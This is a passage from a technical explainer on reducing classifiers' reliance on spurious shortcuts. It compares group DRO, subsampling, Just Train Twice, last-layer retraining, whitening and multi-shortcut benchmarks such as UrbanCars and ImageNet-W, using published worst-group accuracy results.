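| Subsampling to balance the groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 1.5 |
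| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 10.3 |

Group DRO's higher average comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, the differences between group DRO and the methods that balance groups are small enough to be due to chance. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because its shortcut is mild. Only 7% of its training pairs contain one of the negation words, so a network has to learn other features anyway, and discarding 96% of the data hurts performance more than removing the shortcut helps.

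Subsampling depends much less on regularisation, which makes it a good method to try first. Each pass through the data is also about seven times faster than with group DRO, though small datasets may need more passes. On Waterbirds, the best subsampled network trained for 175 passes and the best group DRO network for 6, so the two processed similar numbers of images. On CelebA, they trained for 8 and 15 passes respectively, so subsampling needed far less computation.

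Resampling with early stopping resembles subsampling because training ends before many images in the larger groups have been used. If the four groups in CelebA are sampled equally often, 162,770 draws will include each image of a blond man about 29 times on average, but only about 44% of the images in the two largest groups.

Standard training also did better here than in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, reaching a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA instead of 41.1%. Much of a repair's apparent benefit can therefore come from choosing settings by that measure.

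The groups don't have to be exactly equal in size. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how accurate an ideal linear classifier would be after training on each of 117,649 mixtures of four groups. Its average accuracy across the groups was 92.1% when they were equal. A tenth of the mixtures, including some far from equal, gave at least 91.8%. They also derived which change to the mixture would raise accuracy fastest, which can guide an engineer who is collecting more data. Their theory covers average accuracy across groups rather than accuracy on the worst group, and it assumes normally distributed features.

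### When nobody has labelled the groups

Labelling the cue on every training example is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's own errors as a substitute:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies in an error set E.
3. Train a second network from the start, counting each example in E λ times and every other example once.

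The second network minimises

λ Σ_(i in E) ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ_(i not in E) ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The method relies on the first network learning the shortcut before it memorises the exceptions, so that its errors fall mostly in the groups where the shortcut fails. The length of the first network's training therefore affects the results. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes over the data worked well, and shorter or longer training worked less well.

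The error set for Waterbirds contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. This group made up 19% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. But more than half of the set was waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. These were probably hard for the first network because waterbirds of any kind are only 23% of the data. Leaving them out of the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. Worst-group accuracy therefore depended much more on how much weight each group received than on which individual images the first network had got wrong.

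| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO without group labels for the training data. However, Liu and colleagues used a smaller validation set with group labels to choose settings such as λ and the length of the first training run. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, only 119 labelled images were enough to reach 86.9%, though half that number gave 76.0%. Labelling the images still requires knowing what the shortcut is.

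The advantage over standard training also depends on how carefully the researchers tune the baseline. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, Just Train Twice averaged 74.1%, compared with 73.5% for standard training and 76.2% for simply balancing the classes. On five tabular datasets, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports an average worst-group accuracy of 47.2% for Just Train Twice, 44.7% for a standard network and 46.0% for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees.

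### Balancing classes, and newer methods

Balancing the classes needs only the existing class labels, but it can reduce worst-group accuracy. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned networks for longer than usual and found that worst-group accuracy collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments when they gave the rare class more weight or sampled it more often. They think the networks overfitted the few examples that were rare in both class and cue, such as blond men. Early stopping seemed to prevent this. Just Train Twice relies on a similar kind of weighting, and LaBonte and colleagues argue that its assumptions about how groups improve during training may hold only with suitable class balancing.

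Discarding examples of the common class avoided the collapse, but the effect depended on which class contained the rare group. In CelebA, blond men belong to the rare class, so all 1,387 remained and their share of the data tripled. In Waterbirds, landbirds on water belong to the common class. Cutting that class to the size of the rare one left only about 56 of the 184, and worst-group accuracy fell.

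LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined the methods. They discarded part of the common class, for instance until it was twice the size of the rare one, and resampled to balance the rest. This was the best class-balancing method on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while discarding alone was best on CelebA (74.1%). They also compared the methods by accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels, and this identified the best method on all three datasets. An engineer without group labels can therefore make some choices safely, although accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds is well below what group labels make possible.

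Most newer methods add something to the weighting. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, keep a worst-group loss and add a penalty based on average feature vectors. The penalty discourages the last layer from using the differences between backgrounds within a class, and encourages it to use the differences between classes on the same background. They report worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, compared with 78.6% and 89.0% for group DRO. The large gain on Waterbirds depends on the baseline, because Sagawa and colleagues had reached 91.4% there with group DRO alone.

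*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects published results and sorts them by the group labels each method needs. Its own method splits the training data into two halves by how well each example fits its labelled class. It trains the network to do equally well on both, then refits the last layer on validation data with group labels.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
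|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |
| ProME | Validation data | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |

XRM infers the groups itself, and these figures suggest that methods like it may remove the need for group labels, at least on these datasets. However, the figures come from separate studies with different settings, and studies do not all divide CivilComments into the same groups. It is also unclear how much of ProME's result comes from how it divides the data. On Waterbirds, four versions of the first stage differed by 12.2 points before the last layer was replaced and by only 1.3 points afterwards.

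### Failures with no examples in the training data

Reweighting can only change the influence of examples already in the training set. If the set has no vehicles in snow, there are no such examples to weight, resample or keep, and group DRO cannot compute a loss for that group. Group DRO protects only against changes in the proportions of groups that appear in the training data.

A group in the training data may not resemble the inputs the model receives later. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) describes a test in which a model predicts people's incomes, and levels of education differ between the training and test data. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 8% to 56%, but the model still got almost half of that group wrong.

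Reweighting can be more dangerous when the training data cover a failure only partly than when they don't cover it at all. If the data include snowy cars but no snowy buses, giving the cars extra weight could strengthen a link between snow and the label "car", so the engineer should add pictures of the other vehicles in snow before reweighting. Group labels also cover only the cues that someone thought to label, and a network that stops using one shortcut may rely more on another.

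## Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO and most other reweighting methods retrain the whole network. This is unnecessary if the feature extractor already represents both the bird and the background, and the last layer just gives the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that this is usually the case on the standard benchmarks. Their repair, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), keeps the extractor and fits a new last layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label.

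### Whether the right features are there

To test the idea, they trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that varied in how often the background matched the bird. They then tested each network on ordinary pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
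| Background matches the bird half the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on plain grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was trained without any pictures of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and it misclassified most pictures in its worst group. When the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as the network trained on birds alone. Some of this ability probably came from ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird and was used to pretrain the extractor.

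The networks' scores also suggest why a new last layer might be enough. The score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the two contributions add up, a new last layer may be able to shrink the background's contribution while keeping the bird's.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran a harder test with networks that started from random weights. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a more complicated image in its bottom half, which determined the label. In one version of the training data, the top half always matched the label. The networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on the worst group. The researchers froze these networks and used balanced data to fit a linear classifier, called a *linear probe*, to their features. The probe could tell a 7 from a 9 in the bottom half with 99% accuracy and also did well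 on coats and dresses, but it failed on cars and trucks. When the top half didn't match the label in as few as 1% of the training pictures, a probe could separate cars from trucks almost as well as a network trained without the 0s and 1s.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network learned the right features during training. As a control, the researchers trained a probe on features from a network trained only on the top halves. It still reached 92.5% on 7s and 9s and 92.1% on coats and dresses, but only 61.4% on cars and trucks. For the clothes, the network trained on whole pictures with a perfect link did about as well as this control, so its features, though good enough for a repair, may have been useful only by accident.

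### How deep feature reweighting works

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train the network in the standard way and freeze its feature extractor.
2. Take a set of examples that the extractor has not trained on, and label their groups.
3. Compute the feature vector of each example and rescale every feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. Keep all the examples in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
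5. Fit a new last layer to this balanced sample by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times with different samples, and average the resulting weights.

For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, step 5 minimises

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where zᵢ is a feature vector, w and b are the new layer's weights and constant, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An L1 penalty makes many of the weights exactly zero. This matters because on Waterbirds the new layer has 2,048 features to choose from and only about 500 examples, so it could easily fit them by coincidence. Leaving out the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7%. Averaging helped too. On CelebA, one fit gave about 85% and the average of three gave 88.6%.

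The examples also need to be new to the extractor. Retraining on a balanced sample of the original training data gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments, compared with 88.3% and 70.1% with new examples. The extractor has already fitted its own training examples, so their features differ from those of new examples in the same group. On CelebA, the researchers got 89.0% by keeping all blond men out of the extractor's training data and using them only for the last layer. When a group has few examples, saving them for the last layer may therefore be better than training the extractor on them.

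The table compares worst-group accuracy, in per cent, with results for group DRO from earlier work.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

DFR roughly matched group DRO except on MultiNLI, where it was three points behind. It lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points compared with standard training. DFR needs group labels only for the held-out examples, which researchers using group DRO would label anyway to choose its settings.

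DFR also takes much less compute. Group DRO requires training the whole network several times to find good settings, whereas DFR has one setting to tune, λ. Once the features have been computed, fitting a last layer to 1.2 million images takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

Retraining more of the network on the same small set didn't help. On Waterbirds, replacing the last block of layers gave 90.7%, and training every layer from scratch gave 35.6%.

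Retraining the last layer can change a network's behaviour only to a limited degree. Image classifiers often rely on texture where people rely on shape. When the two conflicted, a standard ImageNet network classified pictures by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on pictures with scrambled textures, which raised the figure to 34.0% but cut ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. A network trained from scratch on these texture-scrambled pictures classified by shape 81.4% of the time.

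### What remains of the shortcut

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried DFR on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their data had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, but none of the malignant ones did, so they had to paste patches onto pictures of malignant lesions to build a balanced set. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

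| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| All test images | 90.1 | 87.4 |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before the repair. After the repair, the worst group was benign lesions without a patch, so the lowest accuracy of any group rose only to 77.7%.

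Some of the improvement may be unrelated to patches. Malignant lesions made up 12% of the training data but half of the balanced set, which would make the new layer more likely to predict "malignant". That alone would raise accuracy on both malignant groups and lower it on both benign ones, as happened here.

The researchers then used activation maps, which show where in a picture a feature responds, to see what the repaired model relied on. Retraining had set the weights of 96% of the features to zero, including some that responded mainly to patches. Some of the features with large weights responded only to the lesion, while others responded to the lesion only when there was no patch and otherwise responded to the patch. The last layer can only keep or drop such a feature as a whole, and some were kept. Le and colleagues note that activation maps can be inaccurate and that their finding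 may not hold for other datasets.

Worst-group accuracy can rise while a model still uses the shortcut because accuracy depends only on which class gets the higher score. Suppose a model computes

score = bird evidence + b × background

and answers "waterbird" when the score is positive. Let the background be +1 for water and −1 for land, and let the bird evidence for waterbirds be spread evenly between 0 and 2. If b is 1, the model recognises a waterbird on land only when the bird evidence is above 1, which is half the time. If a repair reduces b to 0.2, the evidence only has to exceed 0.2, and accuracy on this group rises to 90%.

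The background still affects every score after this repair, so a stronger background cue could lower accuracy again. If the land were five times as prominent in new pictures, accuracy would fall back to 50%. A larger or brighter patch might have a similar effect on the skin-lesion model.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured how much a network still relies on the shortcut after DFR. Each picture contained an object, which determined the label, and a handwritten digit, which was the shortcut. They swapped the object for one from another picture and recorded how much the network's output changed, then did the same with the digit. The object's share of the total change was 69.9% after standard training and 81.6% after DFR, compared with 95.6% in a network trained on data without the shortcut. DFR therefore closed a little less than half the gap between standard training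 and training without the shortcut.

They trace much of the problem to a step just before the last layer. In many image networks, each feature starts as a grid of values, one for each region of the picture, and the network averages the grid into a single number. Chew and Wang found that some regions of a grid responded to the object and others to the digit, so averaging mixed two signals that had been separate. They replaced the plain average of feature j with a weighted one:

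zⱼ = Σₚ aⱼ(p) Aⱼ(p)

Here Aⱼ(p) is the feature's value at region p, and aⱼ(p) is a weight that a small added module calculates for each picture. Training this module and the last layer together on balanced data raised the object's share to 95.2%. Adding an ordinary layer after the plain average reached only 83.0%. These pictures suit the method because the digit and the object never overlap. The method would probably help less with a shortcut such as the colour of the object itself.

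### Why retraining the last layer helps

In 2023, Tyler LaBonte and two colleagues reported that retraining the last layer could improve worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. It was unclear why refitting the same layer to the same mix of groups would help. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested two explanations in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

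The first hypothesis combined two known effects. In neural collapse, the feature vectors of all the examples in a class can shrink towards a single point when training goes on long enough. Common groups would dominate the position of that point and so bias the original last layer. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, and gradient descent should move a last layer fitted to them towards the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, which might treat rare groups better.

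The evidence went against this at each step. On four standard datasets, the features did not collapse even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The new last layer was still some way from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. The distance between a group's nearest examples and the boundary was also a poor predictor of accuracy on that group.

The remaining, simpler explanation is that the held-out data had a better balance of groups. Hill and colleagues varied the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the common ones, separately for the training and held-out data. For a fair comparison, they included the held-out examples in the standard network's training data. Retraining the last layer generally helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and made things worse when it was less balanced. The retrained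 network's worst-group accuracy closely followed that of a whole network trained at the same balance, with correlations above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The correlations were weaker on CelebA and MultiNLI, and equal groups were not the best mixture on MultiNLI.

This also explains why some methods seemed to work without group labels. The earlier experiment on Waterbirds used held-out data from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. Another method, automatic feature reweighting, weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original model gives to the correct class. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. The original model does badly on rare groups, so this weighting brings the groups closer to balance without group labels.

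Retraining the last layer still has an advantage over balancing the data for a whole network. On CelebA, retraining only the last layer with balanced classes reversed the collapse that LaBonte and colleagues found when they gave the rare class more weight, and it matched the best class-balanced network. The approach depends on standard training learning both the useful features and the shortcut, and Hill and colleagues leave open why this happens.

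### Whitening the features

Balancing the data removes the statistical reason to use a shortcut, but the way a probe is fitted can still favour it. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, examine the effect of the L2 penalty. Suppose the background varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 5 along one direction in the features, and the bird varies with a standard deviation of 1 along another. To move the score of a typical picture by 1, the probe needs a weight of 0.2 on the background or 1 on the bird. The penalty grows with the square of the weight, so using the background adds 0.04 and using the bird adds 1. The probe will therefore rely more on the background even if both cues predict the label equally well.

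*Whitening* removes this advantage. It transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and every direction has a variance of 1. Standardising each feature separately, as in step 3 of DFR, is not enough. If 100 standardised features all responded to water in the same way, their shared direction would still have a variance of 100.

Holstege and colleagues fitted probes to the training data with balanced classes but no group labels. On Waterbirds, whitening the features raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points compared with leaving them unprocessed and by 23.6 points compared with standardising them. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Adding it to their version of DFR, which used an L2 penalty instead of L1, improved the result on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets.

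Whitening takes little compute, but it helps only if the shortcut lies along directions with high variance, which may not be true of negation words in MultiNLI. When there are about as many features as examples, some directions have almost no measured variance, and whitening can amplify noise by stretching them enormously. Holstege and colleagues therefore adjust the estimated variances before whitening.

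### A probe as the first test

An engineer can use the same procedure to find out which part of the network needs repair, by fitting a probe to balanced held-out data and measuring its accuracy on fresh examples from each group. The table shows the worst-group accuracy, in per cent, that Kirichenko and colleagues found for five networks. In the last task, a digit's colour always matched its label during training.

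| Task and network | Original last layer | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, starting from ImageNet weights | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| The same, with ten times the L2 penalty | 24.1 | 88.0 |
| Waterbirds, starting from random weights | 6.9 | 53.9 |
| CelebA, starting from random weights | 39.8 | 85.0 |
| Coloured digits, starting from random weights | 0.0 | 77.3 |

A network's original accuracy does not reliably show whether the fault is in its last layer or its feature extractor. The coloured-digit network started with the lowest score and recovered most of its accuracy, while the Waterbirds network in the third row ended up barely above chance. Waterbirds has too few images to train a network from scratch to recognise birds, so no last layer could have fixed that network. It needed a pretrained extractor or more data. Retraining only partly repaired the digit network, which stayed below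 the 94.5% reached by a network trained without the colour link. The digit network's extractor had apparently lost some of the information about shape.

A low score may mean only that the probe had too few examples, which the engineer should check before changing the extractor, for instance by refitting the probe on half of them. If accuracy drops sharply, more balanced data may be enough. If accuracy hardly changes and is still low, the useful features are probably missing or too entangled with the shortcut for a linear layer to separate. The extractor then has to change, for example through new training data, counterfactual pairs or group DRO. If the probe does well, it can serve as the repaired last layer, but the engineer should still add and remove the cue in test pictures to see how much the predictions depend on it.

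## Checking whether the repair has strengthened another shortcut

After a repair, a bird classifier may stop relying on the background without learning to rely on the bird. If the training photographs contain a second shortcut, such as a photographer's signature, the repair may make the classifier rely more on it, and a test that changes only the backgrounds won't detect this.

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives a small example of how removing one shortcut can strengthen another. A linear model is trained on a single case, where a relevant feature and two shortcuts all equal 1 and the correct output is 2. The smallest weights that fit this case are 2/3 for each input. If an engineer deletes one shortcut, the two remaining inputs have to produce the same output, so their weights rise to 1. Reversing the remaining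 shortcut from 1 to −1 now changes the prediction by 2 instead of 1.33. The relevant feature gains weight too, but the training case doesn't distinguish it from the shortcut.

The effect was small on photographs. A simple network had to tell whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, and could use hair colour and earrings as shortcuts. Removing hair colour lowered accuracy from 37.0% to 33.3% on people with earrings but no lipstick. *MiMu* (2025) describes the same relationship when a shortcut is added rather than removed. Models relied less on a background cue when their training pictures also contained a watermark cue.

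### Two shortcuts in one dataset

Waterbirds has only one deliberate shortcut, so it can't show whether a repair strengthens another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. One shortcut is the background, which is either urban (such as an alley) or country (such as a forest road). The other is a smaller object beside the car, which is either urban (a fire hydrant or a stop sign) or country (a cow or a horse).

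In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of images, only the background in 4.75%, only the object in 4.75%, and neither in 0.25%. According to *GRIT* (2025), that makes 3,610, 190, 190 and 10 images for each type of car. The test set has 125 images in each of the eight groups.

Let A be the average accuracy when each group counts in proportion to its share of the training data. The three gap measures are:

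- background gap = A − accuracy when only the background fails to match
- object gap = A − accuracy when only the object fails to match
- combined gap = A − accuracy when neither matches

Li and colleagues then repaired networks using labels for only one of the cues, as an engineer who had found only that cue would. The table gives A in per cent and the gaps in percentage points. A negative gap means accuracy was higher than A. Standard training used the labels only to decide when to stop.

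| Cue labelled | Method | A | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Standard training | 97.8 | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Background | Group DRO | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Background | Subsampling | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Background | Last-layer retraining | 97.4 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Object | Standard training | 97.6 | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
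| Object | Group DRO | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Object | Subsampling | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Object | Last-layer retraining | 97.4 | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Both | Group DRO | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Both | Subsampling | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

Every repair that used labels for only one cue narrowed the gap for that cue and widened it for the other. Subsampling by object labels had the largest effect, probably because it keeps only about 800 of the 8,000 images. In those 800, the object no longer predicts the label but the background still does, and the network has far fewer cars to learn from. Last-layer retraining did less harm, but it also narrowed the gap for the labelled cue less.

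Worst-group accuracy would not have revealed the damage. A standard network does worst on images where neither the background nor the object matches, getting 29.3% of them right (97.8 − 68.5). Group DRO with background labels raised this to 39.5% but lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 69.1% on images where only the object failed to match. Subsampling by object labels raised accuracy slightly where neither matched, from 28.8% to 30.7%, but lowered it from 82.2% to 32.9% where only the background failed to match. That last group is 19 times as common in the training data as the group where neither matches.

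Labels for both cues helped, but subsampling reduced average accuracy to 71.1% because it cut each of the eight groups to the size of the smallest, 10 images, leaving 80 in total.

### A wider gap without a stronger shortcut

A gap can widen even if the model gives the second shortcut no more weight than before. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) analyses a linear model in which each cue adds to the score when it matches the label and subtracts from it when it doesn't. Suppose the car contributes 2, the background 3 and the object 3, and the model is right when the total is positive.

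| | Both cues match | Only the object fails to match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 | 2 − 3 − 3 = −4 |
| Background removed | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The object has a strength of 3 both before and after the repair. A matching background outweighed a misleading object before the repair but no longer does, which Alavi calls a loss of accidental support. In his model, removing a cue of strength s turns a group from right to wrong exactly when the cue matched the label in that group and the group's score was above 0 but no greater than s. Removing a shortcut always raises the lowest score, here from −4 to −1, so worst-group accuracy can't fall as the engineer removes more shortcuts, even while other groups get worse.

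One of Alavi's own experiments seems to be a case of lost support. On a rebuilt copy of UrbanCars, Just Train Twice widened the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4 points. Yet replacing the object in test pictures changed 13.7% of predictions, compared with 18.0% after standard training, so the repaired network did not seem to depend on the object more. The gap varied considerably over the three training runs, so this reading is tentative. Both mechanisms produce new errors, so accuracy alone doesn't show which one caused the gaps that Li and colleagues measured.

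### Inferring the groups from early errors

Just Train Twice doesn't need training images labelled by cue, but on UrbanCars it still handled only one of the two shortcuts at a time. Which one depended on how long the first network trained. EIIL, which also uses an early network to infer groups, behaved the same way.

| Method | Passes through the data before inferring groups | Background gap | Object gap |
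|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 1 | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 2 | 23.3 | 5.3 |
| EIIL | 1 | 4.2 | 24.7 |
| EIIL | 2 | 21.5 | 6.8 |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the order in which a network learns the cues. After one pass, a standard network's answers agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation images and with the object in 60.6%. Its errors were therefore mostly on images with a misleading background, so giving those images extra weight taught the second network little about misleading objects. After two passes, both figures were roughly 71%.

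The explanation fits the results after one pass better than those after two. If the network follows both cues about equally after two passes, its errors should help reduce both gaps, but the background gap became wider than under standard training. Longer first stages of 40 to 60 passes, which had worked on Waterbirds, changed each gap by no more than half a point, probably because the network had by then fitted most of the exceptions and made few errors to learn from.

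### A watermark in ImageNet

UrbanCars is artificial, but Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that occurs naturally in ImageNet. Many of the training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or its contact person. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has this watermark, and a standard ResNet-50 classified 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% across all classes.

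To measure the effect, they made ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with a transparent watermark on every picture. The ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across the models they tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. Even CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet, became 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons when the watermark was present. Its training pictures came from the web, where watermarked cartons are also common.

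They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures and altered copies. Each kind of alteration targeted one shortcut. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, and smaller numbers are better.

| Altered copies | Loss from watermark, all classes | Gain from watermark, cartons | Loss from changed texture | Loss from misleading background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
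| Random watermarks | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Changed textures | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Changed backgrounds | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All three, Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Texture and background changes could plausibly strengthen the watermark shortcut. Repainting a picture in another style keeps the outlines of the watermark's characters and can make them stand out more. Replacing the background leaves the watermark in place, because it lies over the carton.

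The measured effect is weak, however, because with 50 validation pictures per class, the rise from 30 to 36 points is a difference of only three carton pictures. The watermark's effect across all classes hardly changed. In a separate comparison, the watermark gave a network trained entirely on restyled pictures a gain of 52 points on cartons, against 40 for a standard network. But the restyled network lost less accuracy overall, 17.3 points against 26.7. These results show that reducing a model's reliance on texture or background doesn't fix its reliance on the watermark, but they are much weaker evidence than UrbanCars that it makes the watermark problem worse.

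### Last Layer Ensemble

The method in the last row of the table is the repair that Li and colleagues propose. Training one classifier on every kind of altered picture can work badly, because an alteration that weakens one shortcut may preserve or emphasise another. Last Layer Ensemble therefore gives each alteration its own last layer:

1. For each known shortcut, make copies of the training pictures with that cue altered.
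2. Train a separate last layer on each set of copies and another on the original pictures, all using the same feature extractor.
3. Train one more layer to recognise which alteration, if any, a picture has had.
4. For a new picture, combine the scores of the separate layers, giving more weight to those whose alteration the picture seems to show.

If P(d | x) is the estimated probability that picture x shows alteration d, and f_d(x) is the score from the layer trained on that alteration, the combined score is

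Σ_d P(d | x) f_d(x)

On UrbanCars, this method reduced the background, object and combined gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, and average accuracy was 96.7%. Much of the gain came from also training the feature extractor. When the extractor was frozen, the gaps were 11.2, 9.0 and 43.3 points.

On ImageNet, where the extractor stayed frozen, the layer that recognises alterations was important. Averaging the separate layers without it increased the accuracy lost to the watermark from 6.2 points to 17.8. A single last layer trained on all the alterations did nearly as well on the watermark (a loss of 6.7 points), but lost more accuracy when textures or backgrounds changed.

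The method requires the engineer to know every shortcut beforehand and have a way of altering each one. For UrbanCars, the researchers had exact outlines of the cars and objects, which an engineer with ordinary photographs would need to produce. The researchers warn that the method may strengthen any shortcut the engineer leaves out.

No method can entirely avoid this need for outside knowledge. Suppose the training labels fit two rules equally well, one based on the car and one based on the background. Alavi proves that on pictures where the rules disagree, a classifier's accuracies under the two rules always add up to 100%, because any answer that is right under one rule is wrong under the other. The training data alone therefore can't show which cue is the shortcut.

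### Later tests and repairs

In 2026, Alavi reproduced the effect with bird photographs pasted onto land and water scenes, some with a watermark. The background matched the bird in 95% of training pictures, and the watermark matched it in 90%. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing the watermark shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after he removed the background shortcut, to 85.8% after he removed the watermark shortcut, and to 98.2% after he removed both. Accuracy changed in the same directions with a CLIP model.

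The harm was greater when more shortcuts remained. In small pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts, removing four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only some of the other four were misleading.

His repair, PEEL, searches for shortcuts in rounds. Each round applies candidate edits, such as a new background, and measures how far each moves the model's score compared with harmless edits, such as flipping the picture. PEEL then checks a sample of the edited pictures to confirm that their labels are still correct, retrains the network with all the confirmed cues randomised, and repeats the search until no candidate stands out. Measuring the score matters because several shortcuts can support the same prediction, so altering one may move the score without changing the prediction. With the eight shortcuts, a search that counted changed predictions found nothing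 in three of five runs for this reason, while the score-based search found all eight.

The table gives his results on the rebuilt UrbanCars, with gaps in percentage points and worst-group accuracy in per cent. ShortcutProbe looks for shortcut directions in the features and refits the last layer to reduce their influence.

| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Worst-group accuracy |
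|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 8.3 | 10.1 | 61.4 | 20.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 1.2 | 16.4 | 16.5 | 71.2 |
| Last-layer retraining, both cues labelled | 4.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 86.9 |
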